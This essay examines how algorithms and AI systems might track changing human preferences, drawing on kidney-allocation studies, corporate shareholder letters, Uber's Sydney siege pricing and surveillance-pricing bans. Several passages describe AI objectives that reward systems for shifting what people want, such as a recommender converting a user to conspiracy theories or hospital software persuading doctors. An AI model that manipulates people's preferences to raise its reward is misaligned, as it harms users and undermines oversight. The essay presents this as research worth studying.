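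Models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only slightly less often than models fitted to different sessions of the same person. This comparison understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so were more precise than the single-session models.

In an earlier study, *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) looked for signs that people had reasons for changing their answers. They asked 288 people about dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, and asked again about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% switched sides. A considered change should usually last, but people who had switched once had about five times the odds of switching again the following week. Only 16% said that thought or discussion had changed their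 mind about any dilemma, and they made less than a fifth of the switches. Most of the changes were probably not considered ones, although people do not always know why they changed their answers.

### Measuring instability in answers and in models

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind on kidney allocation. It analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. Patients differed in eight features, such as years of life gained, years on the waiting list, dependents and past crimes. Each session again had 60 questions. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, so a person who finished all five sessions saw each of these pairs ten times.

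Response instability is how often a person departs from her own more common answer to a repeated question:

$$\text{response instability} = 1 - \frac{\text{times she gave her more common answer}}{\text{times she saw the question}}.$$

Someone who chose the same patient 8 times out of 10 has a response instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20%, depending on the pair of patients. It was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and higher when the features were more evenly split. In one such pair, one patient had waited longer, could work more hours, had committed no serious crimes and had a healthier weight. The other had more dependents, would gain more years of life, drank less and was less likely to reject the kidney.

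The measure can never exceed 50%, so these percentages represent more inconsistency than they seem to. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 34% on average over six showings, since one side usually comes up more often by chance. People scored 20%, which is more than halfway from perfect consistency (0%) to coin-tossing.

Model instability compares the models fitted to a person's answers in two sessions. The researchers had both models choose between 10,000 random pairs of patients. If $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share on which they agreed and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

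$$\text{model instability} = 1 - \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model instability is 0.4. It is 0 for identical models and 1 for models that agree no more often than chance.

The models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but it helps distinguish a change of mind from noise. The formula removes chance agreement but not the error from fitting a model to 60 answers. That error should be about the same whether two sessions are two days apart or eight, so it cannot easily explain why agreement fell with time.

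### Four patterns of change

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers | Models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Did the same, but started out using more features |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
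| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

"Less stable" here only means below the middle of this sample, so about half of the people would count as unstable on each measure no matter how consistent they all were.

The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models look like people with fixed values who faced many close decisions. The 153 who were unstable on both measures are harder to interpret. They answered faster than the 55, which may suggest less thought. Their weights seemed to shift a lot, but the researchers measured this by adding up the changes between sessions, a total that grows even when later changes reverse earlier ones. Random answers would also make the fitted weights change from session to session.

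Instability made people harder to predict. One method trained a separate neural network for each person on 80% of their answers and tested it on the rest. These networks made 16 more wrong predictions per 100 for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. The gap was only 5 per 100 for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that the researchers fine-tuned on everyone's answers together. But GPT-2 made more mistakes than the individual networks in every group, so its smaller gap doesn't mean it handled instability better.

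Part of the gap is arithmetic, since a model that always predicts someone's usual answer will be wrong a fifth of the time if she departs from that answer a fifth of the time. A better sign of real change is that, for the least stable group, a network trained on one session usually became less accurate as more questions passed. Steady noise would have kept its error high but constant. However, growing boredom could also explain the rise in error.

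The sessions spanned two weeks at most, so the study could hardly capture changes that come from years of treating patients. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the patients were imaginary. A transplant surgeon might be more consistent, or might have better reasons for a change of mind. Only about a third of those who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, and people who drop out may be less consistent than people who stay.

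### One record with two explanations

Suppose a member of a hospital committee answers the same 40 questions in January and March, choosing between patient A and patient B in each. In 20 of them, A would gain five more years of life than B, and the two are otherwise alike. She picks A 18 times each month. In the other 20, A would still gain five more years, but B has waited four years longer. She picks A 10 times in January and 18 times in March.

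The Bradley-Terry model puts her weight on a year of life at $\ln(18/2)/5 = 0.44$ in both months. In January, the two patients in the second kind of question tie, so four years of waiting are worth as much as five years of life, and a year of waiting has a weight of 0.55. In March, waiting makes no difference to her choices, so its weight is zero.

She may have been tired in March and looked only at the feature she cares about most. Or she may have concluded that waiting time should not count, because patients with attentive doctors join the list sooner. She might answer faster in March either way, since people can decide quickly when they are tired or when they have settled on a principle.

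Now the hospital has a kidney and two new patients. A would gain two more years of life, and B has waited five years longer:

| Answers the algorithm uses | Weight on a year of life | Weight on a year of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| January only | 0.44 | 0.55 | B |
| March only | 0.44 | 0 | A |
| Both, counted equally | 0.44 | 0.34 | B |

If she was tired, the algorithm should go back to the January weights and choose B. If she had changed her mind, it should adopt the March weights and choose A. Pooling the answers also leads to B in this case, so it isn't neutral between the two explanations.

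The two groups with stable answers in Keswani and colleagues' study pose the same puzzle, because they came to rely on fewer features. The researchers suggest that mental fatigue could cause this, but so could the way people form preferences, starting with many considerations and settling on a few. The narrowing happened across sessions about two days apart, so tiredness within one session can't fully explain it, though people can also get bored with a survey as a whole. Some of the narrowing may have been a shortcut, because at the end people in these groups tended to rate more features as important than their choices reflected. However, the difference between groups was borderline, and it did not appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

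### Whose view counts when both are hers

Even if we knew exactly why the committee member had changed, we would still have to decide which of her views the algorithm should follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

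Following Alice's earlier view protects her from a passing temptation, but it would also hold her to that view if she had good reasons to change her mind. This problem gets worse the longer the algorithm runs.

Following people's later views lets them learn from experience, but an algorithm rewarded for later approval can get it by changing what people want. For instance, if a hospital judged its software by how often doctors accepted the recommendations, the software could score well by persuading doctors to care less about waiting time. Boerstler and colleagues cite evidence that feedback can shift people's judgements about kidneys. Retraining the algorithm regularly would not fully solve the problem, because the new data would come from doctors it had already influenced.

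When the philosopher Richard Pettigrew was deciding whether to adopt a child, he knew that becoming a parent might change his values. He proposes that in such cases a person should treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves and take a kind of average of their values. This is attractive when those selves will live with the result. It is less convincing for kidney allocation, because the patients have to live with the committee member's decision, and being fair to both her January and March selves does not help them.

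Another standard is the view a person would hold after reflection. One reason to use it, given in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), is that feedback collected right after an interaction may give too much weight to surface qualities and too little to consequences that emerge later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes asking whether the person still endorses what happened, judging by her preferences at the end of a chosen period. But the answer can depend on the length of the period. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses a further objection from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, that a person may approve of an influence afterwards only because it changed her values.

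Reflection still seems the best of these standards for a decision about other people's lives, because it at least requires reasons that the patients could examine. But no formula can identify it from choices alone. Carroll and colleagues show that the same influence can look manipulative in one story and welcome in another, even when the two stories have the same mathematical structure. Each of the eight objectives they compared either gave the AI an incentive to influence people in questionable ways or made it too cautious to be useful. The most cautious approach is to act only if the person would prefer this to doing nothing under every view they might come to hold. That could work for an optional assistant, but a hospital with one kidney and two patients has to choose between them.

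### Ways of updating the algorithm

A simple method is to give recent choices more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply the influence of a choice made at time $t$ by

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1},$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a choice made ten periods before the latest one has about 35% of its influence. In tests on language models, this did better than ordinary training when preferences drifted, and about as well when they did not. But the researchers had created the drift themselves, for example by switching from one automated judge of answers to another, and they scored the model on the later preferences. They assume that present preferences matter most, which is the very point in dispute for the committee member.

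In her case, the person who sets $\gamma$ also decides which patient gets the kidney, perhaps without knowing it. The algorithm still gives the kidney to B if her January answers count half as much as her March ones, but to A if they count a fifth as much.

Noise-tolerant training instead assumes that a person's view is fixed, treats some recorded answers as errors, and tries to keep them from distorting the result. This suits someone who is sometimes distracted, but it would treat a real change of mind as a run of mistakes until the new answers outnumbered the old ones. The simplest versions also assume that errors are equally likely on every question, but the kidney studies found that people changed their answers most when the choice was close.

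Asking people for their reasons could show which of these methods fits, and Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting more than choices. But people can be very good at explaining views they do not hold. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park filled in a survey on moral questions. The researchers then secretly reversed two of the statements, using a glued slip of paper, and asked participants to explain their answers. 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in other experiments came to like the swapped option more.

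A stated reason is better evidence of a change of mind if it also predicts new choices. If a committee member says she ignores waiting time because it only reflects how soon a doctor referred the patient, a researcher can ask her to choose between two patients whose doctors referred them at the same stage of illness. If she still ignores how long each has waited, her stated reason probably does not explain her choices.

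Researchers can also show people their own inconsistencies and let them decide what to do. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had people choose general rules, such as "if I prefer A to B and B to C, I prefer A to C", and then choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule she had adopted, the researchers pointed this out. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third. They had adopted about 85% of the sensible rules but only about 10% of deliberately bad ones, so they were not simply agreeing with whatever the researchers offered. In Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball's *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 596 students reconsidered inconsistent choices about imaginary retirement investments, and on average their new choices were more consistent.

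This method assumes that people recognise a mistake when they see it. That is plausible for lotteries, where the rules are clear and the person choosing bears the consequences. These experiments did not cover moral choices, and a person who resolves a moral conflict one way today might resolve it differently next week. Consistency is also not enough, because someone can achieve it by dropping the consideration that was hardest to weigh, such as waiting time.

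The hospital could keep both the January and the March weights and consult the committee member only when the two sets favour different patients. Once she has rested, it could show her both results and ask her to choose one and explain why, then ask again a few weeks later before changing the weights permanently. This is practical for one official who decides a few hundred cases, but much harder for a developer with comparisons from thousands of people who each answered once, because a single answer doesn't show whether the person would give it again.

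## Social expectations that change after training

One person's answers to a moral question can vary from week to week for no reason she would endorse. Such noise is a much less plausible explanation when a whole society's answers move in the same direction for decades. An algorithm that learned how to weigh stakeholders' interests at the start of such a shift may weigh them very differently from what society expects by the end.

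### What companies say they are for

Rajan, Ramella and Zingales (2023), in *What Purpose Do Corporations Purport?*, used software to find the goals that the 150 largest companies in the United States stated in their annual letters to shareholders:

| | 1955 | 1980 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters that state a goal | 33% | almost 80% | 100% |
| Average number of goals in those letters | 2 | 3 | about 7 |

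The share of companies that mentioned broader social goals, such as the environment or diversity, rose from around 20% in 1980 to 91% by 2020. Most of the change came from companies revising their own goals, not from new companies joining the list.

The trend reversed for at least one goal, maximising shareholder value. None of the early letters mentioned it. At the peak, 59% of the companies with goals did, but companies have recently been dropping the phrase. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted this decline.

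Executives' pay changed much less than the letters. About 96% of it still depends on the share price and other financial results. The proportion of companies that also use measures such as environmental performance rose from 30% in 2008 to 45% in 2020, but these measures affect only a tiny part of executives' pay. Companies that announced environmental or social goals tended to start programmes, such as measuring their impact, but their environmental fines stayed high. Companies involved in the opioid scandal announced various responsible goals after it came to light. An algorithm would therefore learn to pursue about seven goals if trained on the letters, but little besides financial results if trained on how boards pay executives.

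The letters are better evidence of what companies thought people expected of them. In a 2022 draft of the study, Rajan and colleagues found that environmental goals became more common as phrases like "climate change" became more common in public discourse, though the same events may have prompted both. Such measurements also depend heavily on the method. The draft reported goals in 60% of the 1955 letters and an average of nine goals in 2020, while the later version reported 33% and seven. Both versions show a large increase, but a firm that used software to monitor public expectations could easily mistake a change in the software for a change in society.

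### Taxi fares during a siege

Expectations can also surprise a firm within a single morning. On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people tried to leave the area, ride requests exceeded the supply of cars, and Uber's software automatically raised fares. CNNMoney (2014) reported a rush of criticism on Twitter. An Uber spokesperson replied that the higher prices were meant to bring more drivers to the area.

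According to The Conversation, Uber backed down within an hour of its first message and offered refunds and free rides. Eight days later, Curran (2014) wrote on the company's behalf in *An Apology* that failing to stop the price rise immediately had been "the wrong decision".

Public expectations had probably not changed on the morning of the Sydney siege. New York's attorney general had accused Uber of price gouging during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. *Emergency in New York?* (Snyder, 2014) reported that Uber agreed five months before the siege to cap its prices in emergencies, and planned a similar policy across the United States. But nobody applied the cap in Sydney. Uber already knew what people expected, but its pricing software responded only to the numbers of riders and drivers.

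The expectation later spread to less dramatic events. After Sydney's trains broke down in March 2023, the NSW Government reached an agreement with Uber to limit price rises during unplanned disruptions to public transport, announced in *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement*. AAP reported that fares may still rise to attract drivers, but only to twice the regular rate. The transport minister said Uber got "reputational protection" from the agreement. Uber said it had already been limiting fares during major incidents for several years.

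### The fight over personal prices

A newer dispute concerns surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. On 12 November 2026, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 to ban it, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. As of 17 November, the mayor had not yet signed the bill. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that Seattle adopted a ban in October and that three states have similar laws.

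Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, notes that public evidence of the practice is limited and that many of the companies suspected of it deny using it. The expectation is therefore becoming law before anyone knows how common the practice is.

People accept some changing prices. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), the retail analyst Neil Saunders suggests that people tolerate them for flights and rides because seats and cars are scarce, but not in shops, where goods are plentiful. An algorithm could probably learn this sensible rule from past reactions. But the rule would have failed in Sydney, where people were especially angry even though cars were very scarce, which suggests that scarcity doesn't justify a higher price once customers are desperate.

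In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, published a draft policy that would make consumers' expectations part of the legal test for personalised prices. According to the House Oversight Committee (2026), a company may break the law if it fails to disclose that it used personal data to set a price that consumers reasonably expect not to vary in that way. The law firm Paul, Weiss says the FTC treats higher ride fares at busy times as variation that people generally expect. A company that sets prices by algorithm would then have to know what its customers expect and keep that knowledge up to date.

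### Old data and rare cases

One obstacle is that training data describe the past. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned of "value-lock", in which a model trained on a fixed body of text keeps older attitudes in circulation after a social movement has challenged them. They noted that as Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and revisited articles about earlier cases. A model trained on an older copy of Wikipedia would have missed both the new events and the new understanding of past ones. Movements that get little press coverage may barely appear in the data.

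The shareholder letters give a rough idea of how far behind a model could fall. If the share of companies with social goals rose steadily from 20% in 1980 to 91% in 2020, an algorithm that averaged all those years equally would estimate it at about 55%, its level in 2000. If the algorithm instead gave each year 90% of the weight of the year after it, as in the discounting method that Son and colleagues tested, the estimate would rise to about 76%, which is still more than eight years out of date.

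But this delay comes from averaging, not just from the age of the data. An algorithm given the date of each letter could fit a trend and get much closer to 91%. The same method would have missed the decline of "shareholder value", though, so old data are still a serious problem when a trend reverses.

A new expectation also comes with few examples. In an invented example, a ride company has records of 10,000 price rises at busy times, 2% of which led to complaints, and another 20 during emergencies, 15 of which led to complaints. An algorithm that combines the two groups will calculate a complaint rate of 2.1% and leave its pricing unchanged. If it treats emergencies separately, the rate is 75%, and even with only 20 cases the true rate is very likely above 50%.

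Twenty examples are enough here if a person or system recognises emergencies as a separate kind of case. The software in Sydney had no such category. A person who knows what a siege is would need few examples, if any, because she could apply what she already believes about profiting from people in danger. Having few examples is a bigger problem when people have not yet decided what they think, as with some uses of personal data in pricing.

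### Complaints with two explanations

More records do not help if they are the wrong kind. Suppose that a shop with 100,000 customers usually gets 100 complaints a month about its prices, and one month gets 1,000. Before the increase, 2% of customers objected to the prices and one in 20 of those complained. Two very different changes could have produced the new total:

| What happened | Customers who object | Objectors who complain | Complaints |
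|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 2% | 5% | 100 |
| Opinion changed | 20% | 5% | 1,000 |
| A campaign urged objectors to write in | 2% | 50% | 1,000 |

No analysis of the complaints alone can distinguish the last two rows, unless the complaints are worded differently in the two cases. A fairly cheap survey of 500 randomly chosen customers would easily distinguish them, because about 100 would object in one case and about 10 in the other.

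An absence of complaints is just as ambiguous, because online shoppers see only the price in their own browser. Saunders points out that many people charged a personal price would therefore never know. Sales can mislead too. The New York council cited a whistleblower from a major ride company who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way to get home. A pricing algorithm that learned from accepted fares would count those passengers as willing customers.

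### Preferences that the system changes

The hardest problem arises when a system influences the views it learns from. In Carroll and colleagues' model, mentioned earlier, the way a person scores outcomes can change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. In their main example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes such material at first and scores each showing at −100. After seeing some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original view.

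Suppose that leaving Bob alone scores zero and that the system makes ten choices. The totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

| What the system does | Original view | View at each moment | Final view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves Bob alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shows him conspiracy theories | −1,000 | +800 | +1,000 |

In the middle column, the first showing costs 100 points and each of the other nine earns 100. Over $H$ choices, the total is

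$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2),$$

so influencing Bob pays off as soon as there are more than two choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems that aim at long-run engagement have roughly this objective, because they count each click according to the user's tastes at the time. Such a system needs no intention to convert anyone. The conversion simply raises the total.

Using Bob's original view protects him only if someone records it before the system influences him. If the developer first measures his preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by that measure is to keep him one, and to make him one again if he recovers. Regular retraining may not fix this, as with the doctors whom a hospital's software had influenced.

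Making the system less far-sighted helps in some cases. A system that optimizes only its next choice would leave the original Bob alone, because the first showing lowers the score by 100 points. But it would also pick clickbait, which attracts people now and loses their trust later. Another option is to score outcomes by the views people would have held without the system. This avoids rewarding the system for converting people, but it also ignores any improvement the system makes to their views. It also requires an estimate of the views they would have held, which a firm could get by keeping a random group of customers away from the algorithm and asking them what they think.

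Pricing could follow the same course as Bob. If many shops introduced personal prices and customers slowly got used to them, fewer people would expect a single price. Companies might then have less to disclose under the FTC's proposed test, because their own conduct would have weakened the expectation that was supposed to restrain them.

### Echoes between models and their users

With language models, the influence could spread through a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs and repeat them to other people, who become more confident in them, and that the models then learn the beliefs again from those people. Lock-in means that one set of beliefs has become dominant and hard to dislodge.

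Their mathematical model has one AI and $N-1$ people, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone gets fresh but imperfect evidence at each step. The AI combines the people's estimates and reports the result to all of them. They treat it as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions. Let $\lambda_1$ be how far the AI trusts each person, and $\lambda_2$ how far each person trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as their own evidence. A belief that goes from the AI to everyone and back returns with its strength multiplied by

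$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

If this is below 1, the echo fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows faster than new evidence accumulates, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

Trust levels would not stay fixed as the number of users grew, so this threshold is less alarming than it looks for a chatbot with a billion users. If the AI gave each person a share of a constant total of trust, $\lambda_1$ would fall as fast as $N-1$ rose, and population size would not matter. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people trust each source less as groups get larger. The model is also about a question with a correct answer. A contested judgement may have no agreed truth for the group to miss, and the worry is that alternatives disappear before people have properly considered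 them.

Qiu and colleagues then had a small language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, on four topics from an online debating forum. The authority's only information was what the 100 people had said. On all four topics, opinions started out spread apart and converged near one extreme. But the simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't show that real people would behave this way.

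Their evidence from real users is more relevant but less clear. It comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave access to ChatGPT, which covers 167,062 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were, and looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of the model. On their main measure, variety turned downwards after all three switches they could study. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed less variety after new versions, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

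Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage. People may also write about fewer subjects without agreeing more about any of them, so a fall in variety is weak evidence that their values converged. A trial that randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot and tracked their opinions would be far more convincing, and chatbot companies are well placed to run one. Lock-in is a plausible risk with a clear mechanism, but nobody has yet shown it happening to a society's values.

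### Models that can read today's news

The best reply is that current AI systems don't have to rely on what they learned in training. A language model with a search tool can read about the New York vote on the day it happens. If a retailer adds a sentence to its written policy, the model can apply the change to the next customer. It can also discuss a case that appears nowhere in its training data. Given a news report about the siege and a list of fares, a current model would very probably have warned Uber about its prices before Twitter users did.

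This mostly solves the problems with old data and rare examples, at least where a new expectation follows from values people already hold. But the tests of prompting showed that some models resist some instructions. A firm can also enforce a simple rule outside the model. For example, a pricing system that never receives a customer's browsing history can't use it, whatever the model has learned.

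A model can learn less from the news about what people in general think. Journalists are more likely to report on campaigns than on people who stay silent, so a model that follows the news could mistake a vocal group's views for the public's, as a manager might. And if more people form their opinions with the help of chatbots, the news will increasingly contain opinions that models helped to shape.

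Some researchers hope to use models to simulate the public's reaction. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested part of this idea. They gave three language models about 1,200 characters to play, based on real respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, work, family and politics. The characters held around 4,000 conversations on subjects such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers, and kept a memory of earlier conversations. More than half failed from the outset to express their assigned values. Only 2% to 7% drifted substantially later.

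The low rate of drift is only limited reassurance, because a character's values can be stable and still be wrong. Characters with moderate values tended to end up more traditional and more concerned with security than the people they represented. A firm that tested a new pricing policy on a population of these characters could get a forecast that looked certain but was wrong. The models were not the strongest available in 2026, and better ones may represent people more accurately.

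Atif and colleagues did not test whether a model can follow a real change in public opinion. They note that most existing tests of models' values are static, comparing answers with a survey from one moment. A more direct test would give a model only material from before a known change, such as the decline of "shareholder value" in company letters, then gradually add later news and record when the model's judgement changed. The test should also include short campaigns that did not change public opinion, because otherwise a model that changed its judgement after every headline would get a perfect score.

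### Following, resisting and going first

Suppose a model could detect every change in public opinion perfectly. Its owner would still have to decide whether to follow.

A company is often right to follow a change in social expectations, because people plan around what they expect, and a firm that ignores this takes advantage of their trust. But if most customers wanted a ride app to let them refuse drivers of a particular religion, the company should resist, even if its survey measured their views accurately. Resisting may also be right when an objection fades. Passengers might stop minding higher fares for people with low phone batteries because every app charged them and they had given up.

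Sometimes a firm should act before an expectation has spread. Uber could have extended its American emergency price cap to Australia in July 2014, simply by assuming that people in danger are similar in both countries. Acting early is harder when it is unclear how expectations will change.

*ProgressGym* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, is an attempt to learn from the history of moral change. It provides nine centuries of text and 18 language models trained on text from different centuries, which stand in for the people of each period. Researchers can use these to test three abilities: keeping up with changing values, predicting the next change, and handling the feedback between people and an AI that influence each other. The simplest prediction methods extend past trends into the future.

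This lets researchers measure moral change and compare how well different methods handle it, and a method that fails even on the past deserves little trust. But the text of earlier centuries comes mostly from the few people who could write and whose work survived, so serfs' views of serfdom are largely missing. The data also don't show whether a trend is progress. The abolition of slavery and the rise of a cruel ideology could both appear as steady trends, and someone has to decide which one the algorithm should have anticipated. Most people find that easy in hindsight, but it is much harder in the middle of a dispute, such as the one over surveillance pricing. Even New York's ban allows student discounts and loyalty schemes, so an algorithm that extended the trend to "one price for everyone" would go too far.

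Human managers do not adapt especially well to new social expectations. People at Uber first defended the price rise, although the company had accepted a limit elsewhere. Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions. The shareholder letters suggest that many executives change their language faster than their conduct, sometimes to avoid scrutiny. A well-designed system could notice a change sooner and apply a new rule more consistently than human managers do.

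Managers can answer for a decision to follow or resist public opinion, an advantage that better software would not remove. The people affected can argue with managers, sue them or have them replaced. If an algorithm made the same choice, someone else would still have to defend it. This is a reason to keep people in charge of changing the policy, even if software handles most decisions under it.

### Keeping a system's values current

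A firm has four main ways to update a system, and each suits a different kind of change:

| Method | Where it works best | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new choices | Gradual changes that affect many kinds of case | Needs enough new examples, takes time, and may alter unrelated behaviour |
| Editing a written policy | Clear new rules, such as a ban | Somebody must notice the change and word the rule well |
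| Scheduled review | Slow changes that produce no complaints | Staff time, and delay between reviews |
| Referral to a person | Sudden or unfamiliar cases | Needs reliable detection and someone on duty |

Retraining is the riskiest choice for a contested judgement. The new examples may reflect a campaign, or views that the system itself has influenced. Foster and Rawski's experiment showed that training on business decisions can change a model's answers to questions about life and death, so a developer has to repeat its tests after each round of retraining, which adds to the cost. Retraining makes more sense once people have settled on a new standard and there are plenty of examples of it.

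A written policy is easier to change and, like the lung score, easier to challenge. It also records who decided. But a short rule leaves gaps. "Limit fares in emergencies" does not specify whether a broken train line counts or how high a fare may go. The agreement in New South Wales settled both points nine years after the siege.

Referring cases to a person can cover such gaps, but a more cautious system needs many more reviewers. Suppose a company makes 100,000 decisions a day and each review takes ten minutes. Referring one decision in 1,000 takes about 17 hours of work a day, or two people. Referring one in 100 takes 167 hours, or 21 people. A company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to refer fewer cases. It can avoid much of this work by referring types of case instead of individual ones, since one decision about fares during a siege would have covered every passenger.

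Most firms would probably do well with a written policy that people can change quickly, with referral for sudden events and a review at fixed dates. An expiry date, like the one on the lung network's emergency change, means that somebody must defend a rule to keep it. The review should use evidence that the system has not shaped or selected, such as a survey of randomly chosen customers and of people who have never used the service. Reviewers should also ask about practices that customers cannot see.

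None of this helps in an emergency unless someone can act immediately. Uber now monitors public transport in New South Wales around the clock, and its security team has a direct contact in the government's transport centre. On the morning of the siege, one person in Sydney would have been enough, if that person had the authority to switch off the price rise and knew that the company had already promised to do so in New York.
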